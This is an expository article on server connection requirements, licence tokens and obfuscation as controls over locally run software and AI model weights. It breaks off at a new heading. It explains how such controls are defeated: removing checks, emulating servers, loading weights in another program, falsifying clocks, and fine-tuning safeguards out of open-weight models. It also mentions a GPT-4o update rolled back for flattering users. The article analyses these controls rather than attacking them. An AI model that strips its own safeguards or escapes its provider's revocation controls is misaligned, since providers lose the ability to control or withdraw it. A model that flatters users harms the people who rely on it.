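# Server connection requirements as a control over deployed software and AI models

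## Local copies, hosted services and what a server can withhold

Software with a server connection requirement must contact its provider's server before it will work, or must keep contacting it while it runs. Companies use these requirements to collect payment, deter piracy and, more recently, keep some control over AI models that run on other people's machines.

Microsoft, for example, sells AI models that extract information from documents, such as the total on an invoice. A customer who does not want to send documents to Microsoft can download the model in a container, a package that holds a program together with what it needs to run, and use it on their own computer. The container will not start until the customer supplies an account key and the address of a billing server. According to Microsoft's *Install and run containers*, it then reports usage every 10 to 15 minutes and stops serving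 requests if ten attempts in a row fail to reach the server. A customer who loses the network therefore has roughly 100 to 150 minutes before the container stops serving requests. The documents stay on the customer's computer. According to Microsoft's published FAQ, the container sends its type and version, some identifiers, a meter reading and the time.

This works well as a meter for customers who intend to pay. Its effectiveness against a customer trying to defeat it is harder to judge and depends on what the server withholds.

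A trained AI model consists of a network design and its weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. Inference means running the model on an input to get an output. In local deployment, inference happens on hardware that the user controls, as with Microsoft's container. In hosted deployment, the model stays on the provider's servers, and the user sends requests and gets results back, as with most chatbots. Weights are files, and anyone who has a complete, readable copy of them and the necessary code and hardware can run the model.

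### The owner of the machine as the attacker

Much of everyday computer security assumes that the two ends of a connection trust each other and that the danger lies between them, which encryption handles very well. When software is deployed locally, though, the provider's opponent may be at one of the ends. Researchers call someone who owns or fully controls the machine running the protected software a man-at-the-end attacker. In *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection*, Abrath, Coppens and colleagues (2020), who built the ASPIRE framework for delivering pieces of a program from a server on demand, describe such attackers as working in their own labs, with full control over the program and the system it runs on. These attackers can watch the program run, read its memory and change what it does. They may want to steal a key or a trade secret, or break a licence check.

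In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) surveyed 571 papers on obfuscation, the practice of rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. They hold that today's practical protections cannot completely prevent man-at-the-end attacks, in which the attacker controls the machine running the software, and that attackers with enough time and resources will always succeed. Defenders therefore aim to make the attack cost more than it earns. Abrath and colleagues count a protection as successful even if someone eventually breaks it, as long as the provider has had time to make a healthy profit.

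That standard is sensible for a game or a film, but it suits an AI model that could help somebody do serious harm poorly, because the attacker may not care about money and because even a late break leaves a dangerous model in circulation. De Sutter and colleagues also found no generally accepted way to measure how strong a protection is, and only 7 of the 571 papers they reviewed both introduced a new technique and tested the countermeasures an opponent might adopt in reply. When a vendor claims to have made an attack more difficult, it is usually fair to ask by how much, but an answer is hard to get.

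### Four different aims

"Protecting" software or a model can mean stopping people from modifying it, stopping them from copying it, limiting what they use it for, or withdrawing their access later. Discussions of protection tend to conflate these four aims.

Stopping modification means keeping the program on the customer's machine as the provider shipped it. Collberg, Nagra and Snavely, in *biànliǎn*, give the example of online games, where players alter their own copy to reveal parts of a map that the copy holds but is supposed to hide. With AI models, the usual worry is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. People fine-tune models to adapt them to their work, but also to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

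Stopping copying means preventing anyone from getting a working copy, or the valuable part of one, without permission. The valuable part can be small. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, by Collberg, Thomborson and Low, describes a hypothetical small developer whose application is mostly routine code, and whose rival wants only its key algorithms and data structures.

Limits on use concern what a customer does with a genuine, unaltered, paid-for copy. *SECNEURON (2025)* proposes controlling language models on users' own devices by encrypting parts of the models. In one example, a device turns off a model's social-content functions when it enters child mode. In another, a developer licenses different abilities of one model to different clients.

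Withdrawal means that a customer who could run the software no longer can, perhaps because a subscription lapsed or because the provider discovered that the software is dangerous.

Achieving one of these aims doesn't mean achieving the others. A pirated copy can be bit-for-bit identical to the original, and a fraudster can write scam letters with a model he paid for and never modified. Microsoft's containers need a valid account key, so the company can cut off a customer. But the metering data contains nothing about the documents, so Microsoft learns how much the customer used the model but not what for.

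### Use controls and the controls that hold them in place

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the most useful account of how these aims fit together. It separates use controls, which govern who may use an AI system, for what purposes and how, from modification and reproduction controls, which prevent users from altering the system or building another version to get around the use controls. Withdrawing access is a use control.

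A use control can be part of the software or part of the procedure for getting access to it. Suppose a developer does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses. It could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged, vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Use controls work only as long as the developer also controls modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain the model can teach it medicine, and a user who can reproduce it can pass it to people the developer never vetted.

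Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use a system as a tool without giving them the information they would need to recreate it. His main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and decided sensitive cases one at a time. It could enforce these rules because it could see how customers were using the model and block those who broke them.

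Shevlane argues that a developer cannot get the same effect by releasing most of a system and holding back one piece, because no intermediate amount of information permits only the good uses. Users either know too little to run the system at all or know enough to run it however they like. Researchers at Microsoft tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate replies until they found a substitute for that code online, and then they had full use of the model. The developers could not take the model back afterwards or prevent recipients from passing it on.

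Shevlane accepts that structured access can be built into local copies, but calls the attempt "an uphill struggle", mainly because a developer has less control over software running on somebody else's computer. Server connection requirements are an attempt to fix several of the resulting weaknesses. A developer can issue licence keys, and can make licences expire so that it can revoke them, but Shevlane expects these measures to be less secure than their hosted equivalents. The user can inspect the copy, fine-tune it or remove its safety features. Obfuscation and encryption make this harder but do not guarantee protection against a well-motivated attacker. The developer also cannot directly monitor what the user does.

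Shevlane's statement about monitoring needs a small qualification. Microsoft's containers report back, so a provider can still monitor a local copy to some extent. But the report comes from a program on the customer's machine, so the provider can trust it only as far as it is confident that nobody has altered that program.

Sometimes local deployment is the only choice. Shevlane mentions self-driving cars, which cannot rely on always having a strong connection. This is also a problem for server requirements, because the car may be unable to reach a licence server for the same reason it may be unable to reach a hosted model.

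A political objection to controlling access through a server is that it lets AI developers decide who may do what. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone an unrestricted copy lets them use the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. This reply is reasonable, but the developer still decides where no such outside rules exist.

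### Open-weight models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Users can run such a model locally without connecting to the provider's server, so the provider gives up control over their copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these models can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly".

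Casper and colleagues note that developers often surround a model with filters that block harmful requests or answers, and that anyone running the model locally can leave the filters out. Safeguards trained into the weights are not much harder to remove. They read the evidence as showing that the best defences examined by outside testers fail after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A hosted provider can also check who its customers are and watch for misuse, but nobody is in a position to do either for an open-weight model.

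A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was drawing over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, but existing copies go on working. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one.

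Open release can still be justified. Tse and colleagues list substantial benefits, including independent scrutiny, cheaper research, and use where data must stay on the premises or the internet is unreliable. They also note that the largest models take considerable computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

A server requirement is attractive because it seems to let customers keep their data on their own machines while the developer can still switch the model off. Casper and colleagues consider a few arrangements of this general sort, such as dividing a model between the user's device and a server, as possible stages on the way to a full release. They note that these are not open-weight releases, because users cannot run the full model independently. In any such design, if the user's machine holds everything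 the model needs, anyone who removes the requirement has a copy as uncontrolled as an open-weight one. If something essential is missing, control is possible, but users lose benefits of openness, starting with offline use.

### A test for any server requirement

Collberg, Nagra and Snavely build their system on the assumption that the server provides "a service without which the client can't make progress", the client being the program on the user's machine. The heaviest penalty available is then to refuse that service. The system's protection depends almost entirely on this assumption. Any server requirement can be assessed by asking what the server holds that the client needs and cannot make, record or keep.

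Each verb rules out a different way of doing without the server. The DialoGPT users could make the missing piece or find one that somebody else had made. If a reply is the same every time, a user can record it and play it back. And once the server sends something the client needs, such as a key, the user's machine has it and may be able to keep it.

These options date back to at least the 1990s, when Collberg, Thomborson and Low described them in their taxonomy of obfuscation. A seller could sell the use of a program over the network, split the program between two machines, or ship it in encrypted form. They thought that never handing over the program was the most secure option, but worried that network delays would make it slow. If we include AI models, a server can withhold six things.

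| What the server holds | What the server sends | What the user's machine has |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | Permission or refusal, each time the software checks | The whole program or model |
| A time-limited permission | A signed licence token, valid until it expires | The whole program or model |
| A key | The key that decrypts the protected files | The whole program or model, encrypted |
| Code | Results from the missing code, or the code itself in pieces | The rest of the program |
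| Part of the weights | Results computed with the missing weights | The rest of the model |
| The whole model | Finished outputs | A means of sending requests |

Microsoft's connected containers belong in the top row. The model is on the customer's machine, and the billing server returns a status, such as whether the account key is valid or has exceeded its quota.

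## Licence checks that ask a server for permission

In the simplest server requirement, the program requests permission to run and the server grants or refuses it. A careful version has four steps:

1. The client makes up a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the server with its licence number.
2. The server looks up the licence, writes a reply containing its verdict and the same nonce, and signs the reply with a private key that never leaves the provider's machines.
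3. The client verifies the signature with the matching public key, which the developer built into the program, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. If everything matches and the verdict is favourable, the program continues. Otherwise it stops or tries again.

The signature prevents forged replies. Anyone with the public key can verify a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one, so somebody who intercepts a refusal cannot turn it into a valid permission. The nonce stops a user from recording one genuine permission and reusing it indefinitely.

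Google runs a service of this kind for apps sold through its Android store. According to Android Developers' *Licensing Reference*, the signed part of the reply also contains the app's name and version, an identifier for the user and the time. A permission for one app therefore does not work for another. Google signs permissions but not refusals, which is reasonable because a user who wants to run the app gains nothing by forging a refusal. It does not sign error messages either, and forging one of those can help the user, because many apps keep working for a while when they cannot reach the server.

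### The decision happens on the user's machine

These precautions protect the message on its way to the client, but they don't control what the client does with it. According to Android Developers' *Adding Client-Side License Verification to Your App*, Google's service only returns a status, and a part of the app uses that status to decide whether the user gets access. The developer also copies the public key into the app.

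A user who can alter the app can change how it responds to a refusal. They can also replace the public key the app uses to check the server's replies with their own, and the app will then accept replies they have signed. Reading the original key does no harm, but nothing outside the user's control guarantees that the app still has the right one. The client also chooses the nonce, so an altered client can use the same number every time.

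Google opens its instructions for the client-side check by warning that attackers can more easily modify or remove a check made there, and it urges developers to verify licences on a server instead. In *Securing Android LVL Applications*, Johns (2010), who worked on Android at Google, describes how the app forwards Google's signed reply to the developer's own server. The server verifies the reply and refuses to supply any online content to an unlicensed user. Johns writes that even an expert cannot get around a check handled entirely on a secure server. This is true for content held on the server, but anything the app can do by itself remains exposed.

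Android Developers' *Adding Server-Side License Verification to Your App* warns that a user could copy a valid licence reply and pass it to others. It recommends that the developer's server issue its own nonce, a number meant to be used only once. One of its two suggested methods computes the nonce from the user's ID, which gives the same number every time. That number can tie a request to a user but can't show that the request is new.

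### F5's AI Gateway

A current commercial example is AI Gateway, a program from F5, which sells networking and security software. Organisations run it between their own applications and the language models they use. F5 says it routes each request to a suitable model and enforces the organisation's policies.

F5's *License enforcement and usage reporting* describes two kinds of licence check that a gateway makes. At startup, the gateway reads its licence, a file in the JSON Web Token format, and will not start if the licence is missing or invalid. F5 mentions no server contact at this stage. Every hour, the gateway checks whether the licence has expired, and sends usage data and the licence to F5 for verification.

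When the hourly verification fails, the gateway at first only records an error in its log. After seven days of failure it records one every minute, and after thirty days, or about 720 failed checks in a row, it also stops accepting new requests.

F5 lists the same steps for a gateway that cannot reach its service and for a gateway whose licence the service fails to verify. On that description, a customer whom F5 has turned down can keep using the gateway for as long as a customer with a broken network. The separate expiry check only logs a warning or error. Presumably F5's service would also decline to verify an expired licence, which would start the thirty days, but F5 does not say so explicitly in its documentation. It also does not say whether it signs its replies or includes a nonce, so an outsider cannot tell how well the gateway would resist a false server.

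F5 is stricter at the start with another of its products, the web server NGINX Plus. According to NGINX's *Getting started*, NGINX Plus by default handles no traffic until F5 has received a first usage report. After that, it stops handling traffic only if 180 days pass without a report.

These terms are sensible for business customers, who would object if a network fault cut off all their AI traffic within the hour, but they would be poor terms for a provider trying to stop someone from doing harm. The check also controls only the gateway, so a customer with another route to the models behind it can still use them.

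### Removing the check and imitating the server

An attacker can defeat a yes-or-no check by removing it from the client, or by leaving the client unchanged and running a server emulator, a program that answers in place of the provider's server.

Signed replies are a good defence against emulators. LicenseSpring, which sells licensing services, describes them in its *Response Signature* documentation as protection against counterfeit licensing servers. To get past the signature, an attacker normally has to alter the client to accept the emulator's replies, and an attacker who can do that can usually make the client skip the check altogether. Emulation is more useful when the client needs something from the server besides permission, because removing the request would leave the program without it, while an emulator can try to supply it.

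The best-known examples of both situations come from computer games, though most of the evidence is from trade news and anonymous players. In March 2010, two new PC games from the publisher Ubisoft, *Assassin's Creed II* and *Silent Hunter 5*, needed a constant connection. *Ubisoft's DRM servers go down, games unplayable* (Martin, 2010) reported that players had to be online even to play alone or save their progress. Within days, copies appeared that seemed to be cracked, but Ubisoft replied that they were incomplete. On 8 March, after a weekend in which an attack on Ubisoft's servers had shut out some paying customers, GamesRadar's *Ubisoft servers still under attack* (2010) quoted the company's claim that "no valid cracked versions exist".

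Ubisoft seems to have been largely right at that point. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Unsilent Hunter* collected comments from file-sharing sites. Several people complained that their pirated copies of *Silent Hunter 5* had no missions beyond the first, because the game downloaded missions from Ubisoft's servers as the player advanced. Another commenter reported playing the second mission without trouble. Rock Paper Shotgun could not verify any of this but thought Ubisoft was probably correct.

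The protection lasted until late April, about seven weeks after Ubisoft's denial. In *Ubisoft's DRM Cracked*, a short item submitted to the technology site Slashdot, a reader called therufus reported that the first cracks had let people load *Assassin's Creed II* but not get past a certain point, and that a new one removed the requirement entirely.

*Crash Bandicoot 4* did much worse. Activision released it for PC on 26 March 2021 with an online check, and a cracked version was out the next day. PC Gamer's *Crash 4's DRM was cracked after one day* noted that it is a single-player game with no online elements. Techdirt's *Activision Forces Online Check DRM Into New Game* described a crack that removed the check by replacing one file and left the rest of the installation unchanged. Damjan (2025), in *Online-Only Game With No Online Content Cracked on Day One*, pointed out that people who had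 paid for the game could not play it for a time, because the login servers failed on the day the cracked version came out.

The difference between one day and seven weeks is weak evidence, because the games came out eleven years apart and different people attacked them. But if the players' reports were accurate, a game like *Silent Hunter 5* should take longer to crack. In *Crash Bandicoot 4* the server supplied only permission, so removing the check left the player with a complete game. Someone who removed the check from *Silent Hunter 5* would still have needed to get the missions from somewhere.

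Even then, missions are files, and the same files work for every player. Rock Paper Shotgun guessed that a full crack might appear once somebody had played a legitimate copy to the end and collected all of them. If a server sends out fixed content, it delays copying only until one customer has collected everything. A server that computes a new response to each player's actions is harder to replace, because no recording covers what the next player will do. The attacker has to write a program that does the server's job.

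### Checks wrapped around weight files

The provider of an AI model is in a weaker position than Activision was. A game's check is part of the program that the player wants to run, so an attacker has to find and alter it without breaking anything else. A model's weights are in a separate file from the program that loads them. If the check is in that program, a user can avoid it by loading the weights with a different program.

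The check then never runs, however well the provider designed the exchange with the server or disguised the code. From then on, the provider has no more control over the copy than over an open-weight model.

A practical obstacle is that the second program has to implement the same network design and read the same file format. This is trivial if both are public. If the provider has kept them secret, somebody must work them out, perhaps by studying the provider's own program, which has to contain them. But this work needs doing only once for each design. DialoGPT's users were in much the same situation, and they found a substitute for its missing code online.

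A provider can close this route by encrypting the file or leaving out some of the weights. The protection then depends on withholding the key or the missing weights rather than on the answer to a licence check.

### What the 2001 theorem on obfuscation rules out

In ordinary programs, the check and the useful code are in one piece, so the provider can try to make the whole program too confusing to alter. A theorem from 2001 is too narrow to prove that this cannot work, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

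Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, began by defining what a perfect obfuscator would do. It takes a program P and produces a scrambled version O(P) that computes the same function and is not unreasonably larger or slower. O(P) must also behave as a "virtual black box": whatever someone can efficiently work out by studying the scrambled code, he could also have worked out by feeding inputs to P and looking at the outputs. More exactly, for every efficient attacker A who sees the code there must be an efficient simulator S who sees only inputs and outputs, such that

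|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1]| ≤ α(|P|)

Here |P| is the length of the program, S^P means that S can query P but not read it, 1^|P| gives S the length of P, and α shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. This means seeing the code gives the attacker almost no advantage in answering any yes-or-no question about the program.

They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Two small programs illustrate the idea. The first contains a secret password and a secret answer. It outputs the answer if someone enters the password, and zero otherwise. The second takes another program as its input, runs it on the same password, and outputs 1 if the secret answer comes back. Anyone who has copies of both can feed the first to the second and get a 1, even after scrambling, because the scrambled first program still behaves the same way. But someone who can only send inputs has no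 program text to feed in, so unless he guesses the password, he cannot even tell the first program from one that always outputs zero.

So no general method can hide everything about every program. Someone may still be able to hide a particular licence check, and the theorem doesn't show how long an attacker would need to defeat it. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and write that a weaker way of making programs unintelligible could still be useful for software protection. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) argues that practical programs are unlikely to reveal their workings as these specially built functions do, so many techniques could still work on them.

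That may be too optimistic. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure in normal use, but whose secret key anyone can extract from any program that contains it, however scrambled the program is. They found that considering only simple programs would not help much, because their counterexample can be written as a simple program.

A bigger difficulty for a provider is that nobody can vouch for the obfuscators on sale. In a later essay on what the theorem means, Barak contrasted well-defined security, which has an exact statement of what an attacker cannot do, with "fuzzy" security, where an inventor makes vague claims, someone breaks the product and the inventor adjusts it. He put obfuscators in the fuzzy group. Ordinary testing does not help, because a product can survive months of normal use and then fail under an attack the testers did not foresee.

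Cryptographers have since pursued a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. *Visions in Theoretical Computer Science* (2021) praised the first results showing that secure obfuscation is feasible, but concluded that it needed much more progress to become practical, which is still true. According to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in a June 2026 essay that cautious versions would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe.

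Buterin also noted that obfuscation alone cannot stop anyone from copying a program, which would matter for a licence check even if the speed problem were solved. If the client were perfectly obfuscated and the user could not remove the check, he could still copy the whole program and give each copy the same random numbers, clock reading and recorded server reply that had satisfied the check once before.

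Licence checks can still delay an attack, which may be enough to make it unprofitable. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) points out that defenders can also limit how far attackers exploit what they find. For a game, delay can be very valuable. Rock Paper Shotgun disliked Ubisoft's system but still thought it a shrewd way to counter piracy in the first days after release.

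### The case for a check that people can break

In August 2010, soon after Google launched its licensing service, someone published a way to bypass it. Android Developers Blog's *Licensing Server News* (2010) conceded that complete protection against piracy is never possible, but noted that the apps attacked so far had unobfuscated code and that some developers were using Google's simple sample code unchanged. It also quoted the bypass's author, who still considered the service the best copy protection available.

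The argument for such checks starts from the fact that most people are not expert attackers. Johns writes that the basic version already stops casual piracy, meaning users copying an app from one device to another without paying. He wants every developer to build the check differently and change it with each release, so that more skilled attackers have to break each app separately and start again with each new version, rather than reuse each other's work. Google also advised making apps easy to buy, since few people will visit an untrustworthy site for something they can get cheaply and safely in a moment.

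I find this argument convincing for apps that change often and cost little. It applies poorly to model weights, because a general program for loading models needs no new work when the provider redesigns its check, and old weights keep working after new ones come out.

A check can also create evidence of unlicensed use. Johns recommends that developers log the user identifier in each licence reply that reaches their server, because an abnormally high number of checks under one identifier suggests that many people are sharing a single licence. F5 can compare the usage recorded in its hourly reports with what a customer has paid for. The F5 subscription terms give that record some force, because a customer whose subscription ends without renewal must pay for usage to date, delete the software and licence keys, and confirm this in writing if F5 asks. A company that signed such a statement and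 kept running the software would find it hard to claim that it did so by mistake.

Licence checks work best against customers whom the provider can identify and locate, and who have something to lose. They also depend on the client software continuing to report. Careless licence sharing will show up in the provider's logs, but if someone removes the check, the software sends nothing and the provider can't distinguish that person from a customer who has stopped using the product.

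## Licences that expire by date or by amount of use

A program that has to ask its server before every start stops working whenever the network does. Providers can avoid this by letting the client keep the permission for a while as a licence token, a signed file that is valid until a stated date. A useful token has at least these fields:

- the licence or customer it belongs to
- the machine it is valid on, so that a copied token fails elsewhere
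- the product and features it unlocks
- the times at which it starts and stops being valid
- the server's signature over everything above

When the program starts, it verifies the token's signature and checks that the token names the machine it is running on and that the current time falls between the token's start and end dates. These checks don't need a connection to the server. To renew, the client sends the server its licence number, and if the licence is still in good standing, the server signs a new token with a later end date.

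In the yes-or-no exchange, a nonce made each signed reply valid for only one use. A token is meant for reuse, so only its end date limits how long the client can keep using it. The provider can't revoke a token that is already on the customer's machine, so it can only decline to issue another and wait for the current one to expire.

### How long a token should last

Suppose every token lasts for a time L, clients renew at the moment of expiry, and those moments are spread evenly. If the provider revokes a licence on an arbitrary day, the customer's current token is equally likely to be at any point in its life. The customer therefore keeps access for another L/2 on average and L at most.

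If the server goes down for a time d, shorter than the token lifetime L, clients stop working if their tokens expire during the outage. A fraction d/L of the clients in constant use will stop this way.

With 14-day tokens, a customer whose licence is revoked keeps access for another 7 days on average. With the same tokens, a one-day server outage stops about 7% of clients, each for half a day on average.

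| Token lifetime | Average access after revocation | Longest access after revocation | Share stopped by a one-day outage | Share stopped by a seven-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% | 100% |
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | 7% | 50% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3% | 23% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 180 days | 0.6% | 4% |

Doubling a licence's lifetime halves the share of clients that an outage stops, but it also doubles the wait for a revocation to take effect, so the provider has to decide which problem matters more.

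Renewing early makes outages less harmful. If a client fetches a new 14-day token every seven days, it always has at least seven days left, so an outage shorter than a week doesn't interrupt access. But a revoked customer keeps access for 7 to 14 days, or 10.5 on average. F5's AI Gateway works like an extreme version of this, because each successful hourly check in effect renews its thirty-day allowance.

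A customer who expects to be cut off can fetch a fresh token, disconnect the machine and use the token for its full lifetime, L. A provider worried about deliberate misuse should therefore plan for L rather than the average of L/2, which applies only to customers who don't expect the revocation.

The assumption that expiry dates are evenly spread is also optimistic. If a provider introduces 14-day tokens in an update that most customers install on the same weekend, most of the tokens will expire together two weeks later, and a short outage that day could lock out nearly everyone. Giving each token a slightly different lifetime would fix this. Occasional users are harder to help, because someone who opens the program once a month will find an expired token every time and will be locked out by any outage at that moment.

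### Who controls the clock

All of these figures depend on the client's clock being correct. The token contains an end date, but the client has to know today's date to tell whether the token has expired. The owner of a local machine sets its date, and if the clock never reaches the end date, the token never expires. Checking the signature doesn't detect this, because the token is genuine and unaltered.

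A program can store the latest time it has read from the clock and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier one. But that record is also on the owner's machine, so the owner can defeat the check by restoring an older copy. The server could send a signed statement of the current time, but the client would then need the connection that the token was supposed to make unnecessary. A clock inside tamper-resistant hardware works better, though it needs its own power supply to keep running while the machine is off.

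Strict clock checks can also shut out honest customers. In April 2026, PlayStation players reported that newly bought digital games had to go online every 30 days. Sony had not confirmed this when Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* covered the reports. If a console depends on such a check and its internal battery dies, it loses the date and can't check whether a licence has expired until it reaches the server.

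### Denuvo's 14-day tokens

A dispute over PC games in 2026 tested date-limited tokens in public, though much of the information about it comes from one side. Denuvo is an anti-tamper system that publishers have added to games since 2014. Its maker, an Austrian company also called Denuvo, belongs to Irdeto.

Denuvo already used tokens, but they were tied more to the machine than to the date. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* reports that installing a game stored a token unique to the buyer's system, and in many cases the buyer could then play offline for months. Changes to the computer could require a new authorisation, and too many changes could lock the player out for 24 hours. Some Linux players of *Pragmata* reached this limit because the system treated each new version of their compatibility software as another machine.

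Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* dates the method that overcame these checks to late 2025. The method uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system. HotHardware explains that the hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's requests for information about the machine and returns false answers, so the checks pass without anyone having to remove them. Irdeto does not dispute that this works, and by the end of March 2026 it had promised countermeasures, including updated versions of its protection for the affected games.

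Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) reported that on 27 April the last game came off a list of Denuvo games that nobody had cracked or bypassed. The list excluded games that need a server to play at all. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* noted that a Reddit community that follows game cracking keeps the list, and that a few virtual-reality games still lacked a proper release. The list also treats a bypass, which leaves Denuvo in place and tricks it, the same as a crack, which removes it.

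At about the same time, reports appeared that the publisher 2K had added a new kind of token to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. According to Video Games Chronicle, the token expires after 14 days, and the game then won't load until the player goes online to get another. Notebookcheck traced the claim to a Discord message by Andreh, an opponent of 2K who helped develop the bypass. News sites repeated it, saying 2K had "reportedly" made the change.

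Several of those sites also repeated a claim, which Video Games Chronicle credited to Tom's Hardware, that the bypass could not possibly beat the new check because renewing a token requires communicating with Denuvo's real servers. A Reddit user claiming to represent DenuvOwO, the group associated with the bypass, called this far from the truth. The user wrote that the group had updated its versions of the three games and *TopSpin 2K25* to report a date on which the old token was still valid.

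The press claim and the crackers' claim can both be partly true. Without Denuvo's private key, nobody should be able to make a new token, even by imitating the server. But a player with an old token and a falsified date does not need a new one. A hypervisor that already gives Denuvo false information about the machine could plausibly falsify the date too. The counterclaim remains unproven because there is only the Reddit user's word for who they are and whether the updated versions worked. Still, any expiry date that a client checks against its owner's clock has this obvious weakness, and the press argument did not address it.

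If the counterclaim is right, the 14-day limit applied only to people who had paid. Techdirt objected that 2K had used an update to change games its customers already owned. An update can impose a new requirement only on the copies that receive it, so an older copy that is never updated keeps working under the old terms.

### Denuvo's lawsuit

Denuvo then sued an anonymous person known as voices38, alleging that they defeated its protection in 26 games. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo sues anonymous game cracker 'voices38' over alleged DRM circumvention* gives the filing date as 14 September 2026 and notes that no court has tested the allegations. Denuvo does not own the copyright in those games, so it relies on the part of US copyright law that forbids circumventing a digital lock.

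The case provides little evidence of whether the 14-day tokens withstood attempts to bypass them. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that voices38 makes traditional cracks, which alter Denuvo's checks directly and need no hypervisor. Also, none of the 26 listed games is reported to have the new tokens.

The lawsuit may still have frightened other people. Later in September, Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* relayed reports that the group behind the bypass had broken up, which a source in the piracy scene attributed to the lawsuit. According to the article, others would probably be able to repeat the group's work without much difficulty.

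Denuvo has had less success against voices38, the game cracker it sued. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that the company told the court in November that its demands for records had produced no name or address. Discord had only an entry for a deleted user, and Reddit refused to provide any records. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, supplied records for seven accounts with different billing names and connections to several countries. Denuvo asked for another 90 days while voices38 kept releasing cracks.

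### What a delay is worth to a publisher

William Volckmann's *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games* (2024) examined 86 games that used Denuvo and came out on Steam between 2014 and 2022, comparing sales of cracked games with sales of games still uncracked at the same age. It estimated that a crack in the first week costs a game about 20% of its total revenue, while a crack after about twelve weeks costs almost nothing.

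These estimates are observational. Steam does not publish sales revenue, so Volckmann inferred it from signs such as the number of user reviews. Crackers also choose their targets, and if they start with games whose sales would have followed an unusual course anyway, the crack did not cause all of the measured difference.

Even so, the estimate explains why a publisher would pay for protection that it expects to fail. It also makes the timing of 2K's reported tokens look odd, because by April 2026 the three games had been on sale for at least seven months, much longer than the period in which Volckmann found a crack to be expensive. The tokens would make more sense as preparation for new releases.

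Some publishers seem to treat the protection as temporary. According to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026), the game lost its Denuvo protection two months after launch. This fits Volckmann's account, but *007 First Light* is also listed in the lawsuit, so a crack may already have made the protection pointless.

### Counting computation instead of days

A licence can expire after a certain amount of use instead of on a set date. The most ambitious proposals apply this to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Under "offline licensing", a chip works normally only while it has a valid licence from a regulator or another issuer. Once it has done the amount of computation the licence allows, it stops or slows down until its owner supplies a new licence.

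The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but people smuggle them. A smuggled chip that needed licences would soon become useless unless its new owner could deceive the issuer. The issuer could also refuse new licences to everyone in an emergency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt very large training runs worldwide.

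*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a chip licensing system into a licence, a meter that measures use, and a mechanism that restricts the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could measure arithmetic operations, energy, or data moving in and out of memory. It could also measure traffic between chips, because this is heavy when many chips train or run one large model together. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a processor they already have.

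If a licence allows 10²¹ operations and the chip performs 10¹⁵ a second, the licence lasts 10²¹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full speed. It lasts about 23 days if the chip works half the time, and indefinitely if the chip is idle. After a revocation, the issuer therefore knows how much computation the chip can still do, but not how long it will keep working. A limit on computation is more useful than a limit on time if the concern is a large training run.

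### Petrie's firmware design

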